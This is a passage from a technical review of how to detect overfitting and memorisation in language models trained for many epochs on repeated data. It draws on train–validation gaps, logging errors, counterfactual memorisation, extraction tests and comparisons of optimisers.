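The gap behaves much more as its defenders expect when each epoch is one pass through the whole corpus. Chai and Xiong measured it in models of 14, 31 and 59 million parameters, trained for up to 32 epochs on 1 billion unique tokens. It grew with every increase in the number of epochs, and faster in the larger models. Over the 15 runs with repeated data, the gap had a correlation of 0.956 on logarithmic scales with z, the variable that predicts the harm from repetition. The gap and the predicted harm therefore rise together, but this correlation doesn't give the ratio between them, so it can't be used to calculate the harm from the gap.

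Chai and Xiong found a similar pattern across text types. They trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens each. On sources with lower entropy, where a few tokens make up more of the text, the gap grew faster between 1 and 16 epochs (a correlation of −0.91) and validation loss rose further above its minimum (−0.89). Validation loss ended 0.16 bits per byte above the minimum on computer code and did not rise at all on books. With only seven sources the exact correlations mean little, but heavy repetition generally did the most harm on sources where the gap grew quickly.

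The evidence that the gap gives early warning of overfitting is weaker. Chai and Xiong write that the gap changes before validation loss turns upward, but they report this for the three small models, whose validation loss had not clearly turned upward even after 64 epochs. At that point, each model's loss was between 0.0032 below and 0.0015 above its best value from the first 32 epochs. These runs do show that the gap can widen for dozens of epochs without a clear rise in validation loss. A researcher who stopped training as soon as the gap began to grow would often stop too early.

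A widening gap is ambiguous because it can come from a falling training loss or a rising validation loss. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write thousands of realistic documents about invented events, so that no existing model could already know the content. They then continued training several published models on batches of about 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. At first, the losses on the invented training documents and on held-out invented documents fell together. Later, the training loss kept falling towards zero while the held-out loss rose. Only the later phase is overfitting, and one has to look at the two losses separately to recognise it.

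Training loss also helps explain why a run went badly wrong. At 32 epochs on a fixed training budget, some of Chai and Xiong's models ended with losses up to 3.8 times those of the fresh-text runs. In the two largest models, training loss was still falling, so the cause was overfitting rather than instability that had stopped the models from learning.

### Errors that shrink the gap

The discussion so far assumes that the researcher scores the finished model on training and validation text under the same conditions. Many published gaps instead use the loss logged during training, which can differ from the finished model's training loss by more than the gap itself. The table lists the common errors and their direction.

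| Error | Effect on the losses | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout is on when the program records training loss | Training loss too high | Too small |
| Training loss is an average over earlier steps | Training loss usually too high | Usually too small |
| Training loss includes extra penalty terms | Training loss too high | Too small |
| The corpus contains near-copies of validation texts | Validation loss too low | Too small |
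| One split is harder to predict than the other | Either | Too small or too large |

The program normally turns dropout off for validation, so dropout makes prediction harder only on the training text. Scoring the finished model on a sample of training text with dropout off corrects for this. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of how much random data small models can store, does this before calculating what its models have memorised. A similar problem arises if the training program splits words into tokens at random to make repeated text look different each time. The logged loss is then measured on unusual token sequences that never occur in the validation text.

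Averaging the training loss over many steps overstates its current value because the model was worse a thousand steps ago. The error is largest when learning-rate decay makes the loss drop quickly at the end of training, which is when researchers report their results. Forgetting also raises the logged loss. The program records the loss on each batch before the model learns from it, so with ordinary epochs the model last read that text about a full epoch earlier. In the first epoch, the logged loss is measured on unseen text, so the logged gap will be close to zero however much the model has retained.

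With consecutive replay, where each shard is repeated several times before the next, the logged training loss is too low because it covers text the model has just trained on repeatedly. The log would probably suggest a wide gap even where scoring the whole corpus after training finds almost none. A paper that reports a gap should therefore state which training loss it used.

Developers of models with many experts often add a load-balancing term to the loss, which discourages the model from sending too many tokens to the same few experts. If the program logs the sum, the logged loss is higher than the prediction loss. Small errors like this add up. Suppose the finished model's true losses are 2.90 on training text and 3.00 on validation text. If dropout adds 0.04 to the logged training loss, averaging adds 0.02 and the load-balancing term adds 0.01, the published gap is 0.03 instead of 0.10.

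Near-copies of training documents in the validation set are a more lasting problem, because they lower the validation loss itself and rescoring cannot remove their effect. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) estimated how much a single training document can help with a single validation document by comparing models trained with and without that training document. One news report in their validation set also appeared in the training set with identical text, differing only in the prefix of its web address. Training on that copy raised the share of tokens that models predicted correctly in the validation copy by 38 percentage points. The increase was 12 points for another pair, two websites' nearly identical versions of one agency story.

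Simple filters miss many copies of validation text in the training set. For instance, Chai and Xiong's exact-match filter compared whole stretches of 1,025 tokens, so it would have missed a copy that began one word later. Because the model reads the copy again in every epoch, the resulting error can also grow with the number of epochs and hide part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

The difference in difficulty between the training and validation sets depends on how the researcher divides the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues split their invented documents in several ways. In one split, every event appeared in both the training and the validation documents, while in another, the validation documents covered events that the training documents never mentioned. All the models reached a slightly lower validation loss with the first split than with the second. When the team trained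 on short structured fact sheets instead of full documents, the models overfitted almost at once. However, the set of fact sheets was also much smaller, so the models repeated it faster, and the experiment does not separate the effects of format and repetition.

Splitting the documents at random avoids most of this problem. If the split is already fixed, the researcher can cancel any constant difference in difficulty between the training and validation sets by measuring how much the gap has grown since the first epoch, as Chai and Xiong did for their seven sources. The researcher can also score both sets with a model that trained on neither and subtract the difference between its two losses from the gap.

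Four of the five errors usually make the gap look smaller, which favours a researcher who cites a small gap as evidence against memorisation. A validation loss below the training loss strongly suggests that at least one of them is present.

### What an average hides

The gap is an average over millions of tokens, and different kinds of memorisation can produce the same average. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats per token on unseen text. If it has learned 1% of its training text by heart and predicts the other 99% no better than unseen text, its training loss is about 2.97 and its gap about 0.03. The gap is also 0.03 if the model predicts every training text slightly better than unseen text but can recite none of them. The difference matters if the corpus contains private data, which the first model might recite.

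To see what lies behind the average, one has to test single texts. A low loss on a training text is not enough, because the text may be easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared models that had read a text with models that had not. They defined the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

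where performance is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three corpora and trained 400 models per corpus, each on a random quarter of the documents. For any given document, about 100 of the models had therefore read it and about 300 had not, and one set of models was enough to score every document. The models had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs.

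The average of mem(x) over all documents is the average accuracy on training text minus the average accuracy on unseen text. This equals the train–validation gap in accuracy, because a document left out at random is in effect a validation document. On RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in training text and 31.1% in validation text, so the average memorisation score should be about 0.165. The same calculation gives 0.163 for a corpus of web pages and 0.168 for a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

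Scores for individual documents varied widely around that average. An automatically generated notice about stock options scored 0.04, and an old press release written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. About 85% of the RealNews documents never scored above 0.2. Total memorisation grew with the number of epochs, as did a long tail of high-scoring documents, and no document's score fell meaningfully. These models trained far longer than most, since their validation accuracy began to fall at around the fifth epoch, and stopping earlier would produce smaller scores.

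Counterfactual memorisation misses text that occurs many times in the corpus. If a licence notice appears in a thousand documents, leaving one out changes nothing, so the score is close to zero even if every model can reproduce the notice. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with near-copies, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). The score is also low for garbled text that the models could not learn even after training on it.

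The method requires hundreds of training runs. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy risks, reduces this to two models for texts that each have an even chance of being in the training set. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many such pairs of models, but it can be far off for a single text. Zhang and colleagues had rejected the related idea of training two models that differ in one document, because the randomness of a single training run hides the document's effect. In their data, document rankings from separate groups of models agreed well only with about 96 models or more.

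### Memorisation before a visible gap

If a few texts can have high scores while the average stays low, memorisation should sometimes be present before a gap appears. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, found this in image models. They trained variational autoencoders, which learn to assign probabilities to images, on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their memorisation score is an image's log probability under models trained on it minus its log probability under models not trained on it.

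At the higher of two learning rates, a gap eventually opened between training and test loss, but the most strongly memorised images already had high memorisation scores before then. At the lower learning rate, no gap appeared, and memorisation was weaker but still present. One image had a log probability of about −178 when the models had not trained on it and about −97 when they had. The second value is typical for images of the same digit, so including that one image in training raised its log probability from that of an extreme outlier to that of an ordinary example.

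Studies of text also find early memorisation, though language models differ in many ways from image models of this kind. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows the training of Pythia, a family of openly published language models. Much of the memorisation took place in the first 20,000 training steps, and a good deal of it came before the models' scores on a test of basic grammar first levelled off, at around step 10,000. Tests of exact recall detected this memorisation late, because a model often predicts most tokens of a passage correctly well before it can reproduce the whole passage without a mistake.

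Kirchenbauer and colleagues recorded the end of this process by giving their models the beginning of each invented document and checking whether they produced the last 50 tokens exactly. With enough epochs, the strongest models could do this for documents they had trained on, while the rate for held-out documents stayed near zero. The models' loss on held-out web text did not worsen comparably. A gap calculated only on the web text, which made up 95% of each batch, would not have revealed the memorisation.

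### How much a model can store

Model size also limits the gap. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the information a model stores about its particular dataset, called unintended memorisation, from the information it stores about the process that produced the data. Because the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random data, which contains nothing general to learn, so everything a model can predict must be memorised. They estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on increasingly large sets of ordinary text, the models memorised until this capacity was full, after which unintended memorisation decreased and the models began to generalise.

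The constant is not settled. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applies the same approach to its own family of small models and finds 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier value. It also notes that such a figure is the most its models stored from the datasets tried, and that they may be able to store more.

Even a rough estimate of a model's capacity helps in judging a gap. The gap, converted to bits per token and multiplied by the number of unique tokens, is roughly the amount of text-specific information in the model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 360 million bits. For a corpus of 500 million tokens, that is 0.72 bits, or 0.5 nats, per token, so a large gap is possible. If the corpus has 20 billion tokens, the capacity is only about 0.012 nats per token, so the gap has to be small however many epochs the model trains for,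 and reporting it adds almost no information. According to the formula in the previous section, repetition also does very little harm with a corpus of that size. Both calculations apply a constant from random data to natural text, so they give only the order of magnitude.

### Reciting training text

Many studies test for memorisation by extraction, which means giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues with the original words. Morris and colleagues, among others, have questioned this evidence, because a capable model can sometimes complete text it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply that extraction is good evidence if the experimenter also tests comparable text the model cannot have seen. They add that some of the supposedly unseen text in the critics' studies had near-copies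 in the training data.

One study tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and a public training corpus, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. A study that tested only training text would have counted all 7.54% as memorised. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so a long exact match is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a short one.

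Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test for single passages. The experimenter calculates the probability that the model assigns to the true continuation, and does the same for N unseen control passages. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls with a probability at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small value means that hardly any unseen passages are as predictable as the one under test. With 5,000 controls, the smallest possible value is about 0.02%. The test's reliability depends on how closely the controls match the tested passages. If the controls are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, ordinary predictability will look like memorisation, just as a badly chosen validation set distorts the gap.

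The same comparison shows how much extraction can miss. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model, on four books from its training data, and matched each with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the matched book, after removing quotations from older works. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, just under a third of another book and practically nothing of the fourth. Yet sampling the model 100,000 times per passage could be expected to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The other memorised passages had probabilities far above the baseline, but still so low that the model would almost never produce them.

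Failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it. Even when extraction succeeds, it does not show that repetition made the model worse at predicting new text. The controls measure how well the same model predicts unseen passages, but assessing the harm from repetition requires a comparison with how well a model trained on fresh text would predict them.

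## Whether validation loss is still falling

Researchers who train for many epochs often point to the validation curve. If validation loss was still falling when training stopped, as it was after about fourteen epochs in Ternovtsii and Bilak's study, then the last passes were still improving predictions on unseen text. This evidence bears directly on overfitting and takes no extra work to collect, because most training programs record validation loss anyway. But a model can be far from overfitting and still do much worse than if it had been trained on fresh text, and validation loss can fall at the end of a run for reasons that have little to do with the extra epochs.

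### Why the curve turns upward

The definition of the train–validation gap can be rearranged as

validation loss = training loss + gap

With ordinary epochs, training loss falls and the gap between training and validation loss widens. Validation loss falls as long as training loss drops faster than the gap grows. Training loss has less and less room to fall, so the gap usually ends up growing faster than training loss drops, and validation loss starts to rise.

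Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's training loss is 3.20 nats after two epochs, 3.00 after four, 2.85 after eight and 2.75 after sixteen, while the gap between validation and training loss grows from 0.09 to 0.15, 0.27 and 0.46. Validation loss is then 3.29, 3.15, 3.12 and 3.21. It falls until about eight epochs and then rises, although neither training loss nor the gap changes abruptly at that point, and the gap has already tripled by then.

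If validation loss is still falling, it has not yet reached its minimum. How informative this is depends on where the minimum is likely to be.

### Where the minimum lies

Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 2 billion non-embedding parameters, on the same 1 billion unique tokens of CommonCrawl text. They trained a separate model for each number of epochs up to 32, then estimated the minimum of each size's validation loss curve by fitting a parabola through the lowest measured loss and its two neighbours. Five of the eight sizes had a minimum within 32 epochs.

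| Parameters | Epochs at the minimum | 8 epochs minus 1 epoch, bits per byte | 32 epochs minus 1 epoch, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.088 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.085 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.102 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | −0.068 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | −0.045 | +0.496 |

The one-epoch run at 511 million parameters came out unusually high, which exaggerates the gains in that row. The trend is clear all the same: larger models reach the minimum sooner and deteriorate faster beyond it. Chai and Xiong summarise the five minima as

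R at the minimum ≈ 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51

so doubling the corpus, or halving the model, allows about 42% more epochs. With only five points the exponent is uncertain, and leaving out one model at a time moves it between 0.39 and 0.61.

The formula fails for the three smallest models, whose validation loss had not clearly started to rise after 64 epochs. It predicts that the loss of the 59-million-parameter model reaches its minimum at about 19 epochs. For models this small, a loss that is still falling is weak evidence that later passes are adding much, because the curve flattens out and may not rise for dozens of epochs even when they add little.

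When the corpus grows with the model, validation loss reaches its minimum after about the same number of epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, and on CommonCrawl text the minimum came between 3.7 and 4.4 epochs. On computer code it came earlier, at 3.1 epochs for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest. On CommonCrawl, loss was still lower after twelve epochs than after one at every model size, but on code it was 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher.

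The number of repetitions at which validation loss is lowest also depends on the other text in the training mix. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small collection of text in one language or subject with an unlimited supply of other text, in more than 2,000 runs. One series combined 50 million tokens of German with English text. As in other experiments, loss on held-out German fell and then rose as repetition increased, but the best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20. A model with 101 million parameters did best when German made up 9.5% of its training tokens, and a model with 539 million parameters did best at 1.9%. Because the larger models were trained for longer, both figures come to about 20 passes over the German text. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance for repetition to the fresh English text,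 which they say keeps the model from fitting the German too closely.

Validation loss starts rising much later in diffusion language models, which learn by restoring partly hidden text. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained about 24,000 of these models with different sizes, corpora and numbers of epochs. Given enough epochs, validation loss rose for every model size and corpus. Their fitted law puts the minimum at a number of epochs proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, with exponents fairly close to Chai and Xiong's. But for 1 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, the law puts the minimum at 260 epochs, whereas Chai and Xiong measured it at 4.1 for a standard model of that size.

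Part of that difference may be an error in the fit, since Ni and colleagues found that their law tends to predict more epochs and smaller models than the best runs used. The law's most striking prediction is that a 10-billion-parameter model could make nearly 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. This is pure extrapolation, as such a run would involve more than a quadrillion training tokens.

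The direction of the difference is better established. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) compared a standard model, a full diffusion model and a hybrid that took partly hidden text as input but used the standard model's training loss. The standard model's validation loss began to rise at around 10,000 steps, while the other two kept improving and performed almost identically. The tolerance for repetition thus seems to come mostly from the altered input, since each pass hides different words.

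These results suggest that no single number of epochs is safe for every model. After fourteen epochs over a billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters would be just short of its minimum validation loss, while one with 2 billion would be far past it. Finding that a particular model's validation loss is still falling is therefore useful, because it replaces a rough prediction with a measurement.

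### A falling curve can hide a growing cost

A model trained on repeated text can keep improving while it falls further behind a matching model trained on fresh text. Its validation loss keeps falling until the gap between the two models' losses grows as fast as the fresh-text model's loss falls, and by then the gap may be considerable.

Chai and Xiong observed this in a 59-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion unique tokens. Its loss fell through 16 epochs, but the gap between it and the lower curve for fresh text kept widening. Their other runs at this size allow a more detailed comparison of repeated passes over 1 billion tokens with fewer passes over 4 billion.

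| Training tokens | Loss, 1 billion unique tokens | Loss, 4 billion unique tokens | Difference, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.0668 (4 epochs) | 1.0605 (1 epoch) | 0.006 |
| 8 billion | 1.0513 (8 epochs) | 1.0381 (2 epochs) | 0.013 |
| 16 billion | 1.0443 (16 epochs) | 1.0226 (4 epochs) | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 1.0401 (32 epochs) | 1.0125 (8 epochs) | 0.028 |

The loss with the smaller corpus falls in every row, so it passes the test each time, but its gap to the loss with 4 billion unique tokens more than quadruples. The full harm from repetition is larger than this gap, because from the second row on the models with 4 billion unique tokens were also trained on repeated text.

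Even at the lowest point of its U-shaped validation curve, a model trained on repeated data has a higher loss than the same amount of training on fresh text would have given. The 252-million-parameter model did best at about eight epochs over 1 billion tokens, with a loss of 0.9988. One pass over 4 billion fresh tokens gave 0.9955 with half the training. Extending the model's one-epoch curve suggests that 8 billion fresh tokens would have lowered the loss by about 0.03 bits per byte compared with the eight-epoch run. That is a large gap when judging whether a published result would hold on fresh text, especially if the result concerns differences between models of a few thousandths of a bit per byte.

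### Learning-rate decay lowers the loss anyway

Validation loss can fall because the learning rate is shrinking. For most of a run, the updates are large and each is computed from a small batch of text, so the parameters keep moving around the values that would give the lowest loss. When the learning rate shrinks, the parameters settle and the loss drops. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, held the learning rate constant and then reduced it sharply over the last tenth of training. Loss fell much faster in that last tenth than before. A researcher who looks only at the final checkpoints of such a run will usually find a falling curve, whether or not the last epochs taught the model anything new.

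When the learning rate is constant and then decays briefly, measuring the slope of the validation loss before the decay begins keeps the decay's effect out of the measurement. Other schedules lower the rate gradually throughout training, which spreads this effect over the whole curve and makes it harder to separate from learning.

Decay also affects fresh-text and repeated runs differently. Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on about 805 million tokens and recorded the validation loss at every tenth of the run. Some models made eight passes over a corpus of about 100 million tokens. For others, half of the training text was fresh and the other half was a subset of about 13 million tokens repeated 32 times. At each point, they subtracted the loss of a model that had trained only on fresh text for just as long.

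Halfway through training, the eight-pass models looked clearly better, with an excess loss of 0.068 bits per byte against 0.116 for the models with the heavily repeated subset. As the learning rate decayed over the last fifth of training, the excess loss of the eight-pass models rose from 0.113 to 0.169, while that of the repeated-subset models stayed near 0.14. The eight-pass models became the worse of the two only in the last tenth of the run, so a researcher who stopped at 90% to save computation would have picked the wrong condition.

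The extra validation loss from eight passes rose by about 0.015 per tenth of training between the halfway mark and the start of the learning-rate decay, and by about 0.028 per tenth afterwards. One plausible reason is that small steps let a model fit the details of familiar text more closely, which helps less with unseen text. But the decay coincided with the last two passes, when the extra loss from repetition might have grown faster anyway.

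### Why each length needs its own run

The loss curve from a single sixteen-epoch run does not show the best number of epochs, because only its final point includes the full benefit of learning-rate decay. Suppose that a completed eight-epoch run would reach 3.00 nats and a completed sixteen-epoch run 3.02. Halfway through the longer run, the learning rate is still high and the loss might be 3.08. The curve then falls from 3.08 to 3.02, and the researcher wrongly concludes that sixteen epochs are better than eight.

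The solution is to train a separate model for each number of epochs, each with a learning rate that decays to the end of its own schedule. All the minima in the table above come from runs of this kind. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs together process 31 epochs of text, nearly twice as much as the longest run alone. Researchers can use less compute by keeping the learning rate constant for most of one run, saving the model at several points, and giving each saved copy its own short decay.

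Other changes of settings can also cause a temporary drop. In another experiment by Chai and Xiong, models with 45 million parameters made 16 passes over a corpus of about 100 million tokens. The program split words into tokens at random for the first half of training, so that repeated text looked different each time, then split them normally for the second half. After the switch, validation loss fell from 1.232 to 1.225 bits per byte by about 55% of the way through the run. The models then overfitted badly, and validation loss climbed to 1.364 by the end. The learning-rate decay in the last fifth of the run did not bring it back down.

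Learning-rate decay normally lowers validation loss, so a rise in validation loss during decay is strong evidence of overfitting.

### Second descents and the choice of a stopping point

Validation loss sometimes falls, rises and then falls again during a single long run, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. It became widely known in 2019 through work on image classifiers, and seems to be rare in language modelling, at least in runs of ordinary length. Ni and colleagues saw it in a small share of their runs with many epochs, and cut off the later part of those curves before fitting their law, which allows for only one minimum. A rising curve therefore shows that the model has passed a minimum, but a lower one could still follow, though this is unlikely.

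Researchers who find a minimum usually stop there and report its loss. If they choose the stopping point on the validation text, the reported loss will be slightly too low, because the lowest measurement is partly due to chance. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte. The lowest of the ten will then be about 0.003 below the true value on average. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their random variation, so the real error is likely to be smaller, but the extra loss from a second epoch is often no larger than 0.003.

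A separate test text solves the problem. Chai and Xiong set aside about a million tokens per source for choosing settings and another million for the final measurement. When they compared models with 45 and 185 million parameters, they chose the best number of epochs on the first set, then scored all the models on the second. In three of four cases, four epochs was best on both sets. For the smaller model on computer code, two epochs was best on the first set and four on the test set, by 0.0006. That difference is too small to matter, but the exact position of a minimum is often uncertain by a factor of two, as it was here.

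### Copying before and after the upturn

A falling validation loss also does not rule out memorisation in the narrower sense, where a model reproduces its training text. Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, found that ordinary language models memorise a good deal before their validation loss starts to rise. In some small diffusion models, however, memorisation and the rise in validation loss begin together.

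Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on tiny samples of Wikipedia text, from 16,384 to 262,144 characters. At regular intervals they generated 1,024 texts with the model and measured, character by character, how closely each matched the nearest training text. Validation loss fell at first, then rose suddenly just as the model began to produce exact or nearly exact copies. The number of training steps before this happened grew in proportion to the sample size, so for a fixed batch size it took about the same number of epochs each time.

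They found the same pattern in image models with about half a billion parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small pictures. In another experiment, they trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 photographs of faces. Until copying began, the two models generated nearly identical faces when given the same random starting noise. Afterwards, each model's faces became more like those in its own training set. So before the upturn, the models had learned something about faces in general rather than about particular photographs.

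This coincidence is not general, so a falling validation loss is not good evidence that a model isn't copying. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained six image models for about a million steps on 128 to 4,096 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Validation loss fell throughout training in all six, but by the end every image generated by five of them counted as a copy of a training picture. The exception was the model with the largest training set.

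It is unclear why the two studies disagree, since they used different pictures and different networks. Sule and colleagues propose tracking the curvature of the loss instead, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the picture changes slightly. On held-out pictures, curvature reached a minimum and then rose once the models were copying heavily, while validation loss gave no sign of the copying. Nobody has yet tested this measure on language models trained for several epochs, so for text it is still safer to check for copying directly.

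### When loss rises and task scores improve

Validation loss can also rise while the model gets better at the tasks its developers care about. The most striking example comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an already capable model further on a small set of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used reasoning traces as the examples. These are long worked solutions written by other language models.

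Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one trace per update, and varied the number of different traces and how often each was repeated. The combinations ranged from 51,200 traces used once each to 200 traces used 256 times each. Each combination had a separate, complete run with its own learning-rate schedule. They tuned the learning rate on the single-pass runs, which if anything favoured those runs. The table gives the average share of correct answers on two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

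| Epochs | Different traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled the scores of all three models, even though Olmo3-7B was severely overfitting by the usual definition. Its loss on 1,000 held-out traces rose substantially while its training loss approached zero, and after 32 epochs its top prediction was correct for every token in the training traces that the team checked. But Olmo3-7B's score levelled off, and the smallest model's score peaked at eight epochs and had fallen by more than half by epoch 128.

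Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the repeated traces bring out abilities the model had acquired in pre-training. In their account, as the model becomes more confident in its own way of reasoning, it predicts other models' traces less well but still solves problems. They have not established a mechanism and present the effect as an open problem.

Figures in their appendix suggest that most of the improvement on the science questions came from learning to finish reasoning and give an answer within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished only 31% of its attempts after a single epoch, but 99% after 16 epochs over fewer traces. Among finished attempts, 43% were correct after one epoch and 41% after sixteen. The one-epoch model may have finished mostly easier questions, so these figures could hide some improvement in reasoning. Training on traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as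 training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models were learning how to conduct and conclude a long argument more than they were learning facts.

Little of this carries over directly to pre-training, where a model has no earlier abilities to bring out and has to learn the language from the text it is repeating. A weaker version of the effect still appears. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a standard model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion unique tokens. Its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving after its validation loss started rising.

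Validation loss can rise while a multiple-choice score improves, because the loss depends on the probability of the correct text and the score depends only on whether the correct option is more probable than the others. Suppose the loss on the correct option rises from 3.0 to 3.5 nats and the loss on the most probable wrong option rises from 2.9 to 4.2. The model now predicts the correct text less well, but its answer has changed from wrong to right. An overconfident model, which assigns very low probabilities to text it does not expect, can easily produce such changes.

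In pre-training, test scores can keep improving after validation loss starts to rise, but they seem to decline eventually. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, the standard model's validation loss started to rise at around 10,000 steps, and its scores on two common-sense tests began to decline at around 30,000. Before the loss starts to rise, the two measures usually agree. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compared eight models trained on repeated text, seven of them with some method of varying it. All seven had lower validation loss and a higher average score on five tests than the model without variation, although the ranking by loss did not exactly match the ranking by score.

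A rising validation loss is stronger evidence that a model is getting worse at predicting text than that it is becoming less useful. Most studies that compare designs on small corpora report validation loss or perplexity as their main result, so good task scores would not make up for a rise in loss in those studies.

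## Comparing models trained on the same repeated data

Researchers who only want to rank model designs can address concerns about memorisation without measuring it. If two designs are trained on the same texts, in the same order and equally often, both have the same opportunity to fit the corpus. Repetition should therefore add the same amount to both losses, and subtracting one loss from the other should remove it. Ternovtsii and Bilak use this argument to defend their comparison of routing schemes.

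Subtracting one model's loss from the other's removes much of the effect of conditions they share. Both losses rise if the validation text is unusually hard or the corpus covers some topic poorly, and an unlucky order of texts can also hurt both models. A paired comparison also directly tests how the models rank, whereas a small train–validation gap or a falling validation curve describes only one model at a time. But the argument needs one more assumption, which is easy to miss until the comparison is written out in algebra.

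### The assumption behind the subtraction

Let L_A and L_B be the validation losses of the two designs after repeated training. Let F_A and F_B be the losses they would have reached on the same number of fresh tokens, and C_A and C_B their costs of repetition. By the definition of the cost,

L_A = F_A + C_A and L_B = F_B + C_B

so that

L_B − L_A = (F_B − F_A) + (C_B − C_A)

A's observed advantage is its advantage on fresh text plus the amount by which B's penalty from repetition exceeds A's. The penalties cancel only if they are equal. Sharing the data gives both models the same U and R, but the penalty also depends on the model and its training. The penalty formulas include model size, so they predict different penalties for two models of different sizes on the same corpus.

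Near-copies of validation text in the training corpus cause a similar problem. They lower both models' validation loss, but lower it more for the model that memorises more readily, so the effect may not cancel out when the two models are compared.

The algebra also gives a useful bound. Repetition rarely lowers validation loss compared with fresh text, so C_A is normally zero or more. If A is ahead by more than B's whole cost, A must then be ahead on fresh text too, because

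F_B − F_A = (L_B − L_A) − C_B + C_A

and the right-hand side is positive. A sceptic therefore needs only an estimate of the losing model's cost. For a model with 100 million parameters trained for four epochs on 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula gave a cost of about 0.012 bits per byte. An advantage of 0.03 would survive even if that estimate were too low by a factor of two. An advantage of 0.005 might not.

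### An optimiser comparison that reverses

Chai and Xiong compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW in twelve runs of a 59-million-parameter model on a mixture of seven text sources. Every run processed 3.2 billion tokens with the same architecture and batch size. A run of R epochs used a corpus of 3.2/R billion unique tokens. The one-epoch runs therefore provide a measured fresh-text baseline for the others.

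| Epochs | Muon's loss | AdamW's loss | AdamW minus Muon | Muon's cost | AdamW's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.153 | 0.040 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.115 | 1.154 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.124 | 1.158 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 1.161 | 1.189 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 16 | 1.280 | 1.283 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.131 |
| 32 | 1.868 | 1.761 | −0.107 | 0.755 | 0.608 |

All values are in bits per byte, and the differences come from the unrounded losses. Muon is better by 0.040 on fresh text, but AdamW is better by 0.107 after 32 epochs, because repetition raised Muon's loss by 0.147 more than AdamW's. Someone who had only the last row would pick the wrong optimiser for fresh text, even though both models trained on the same repeated corpus.

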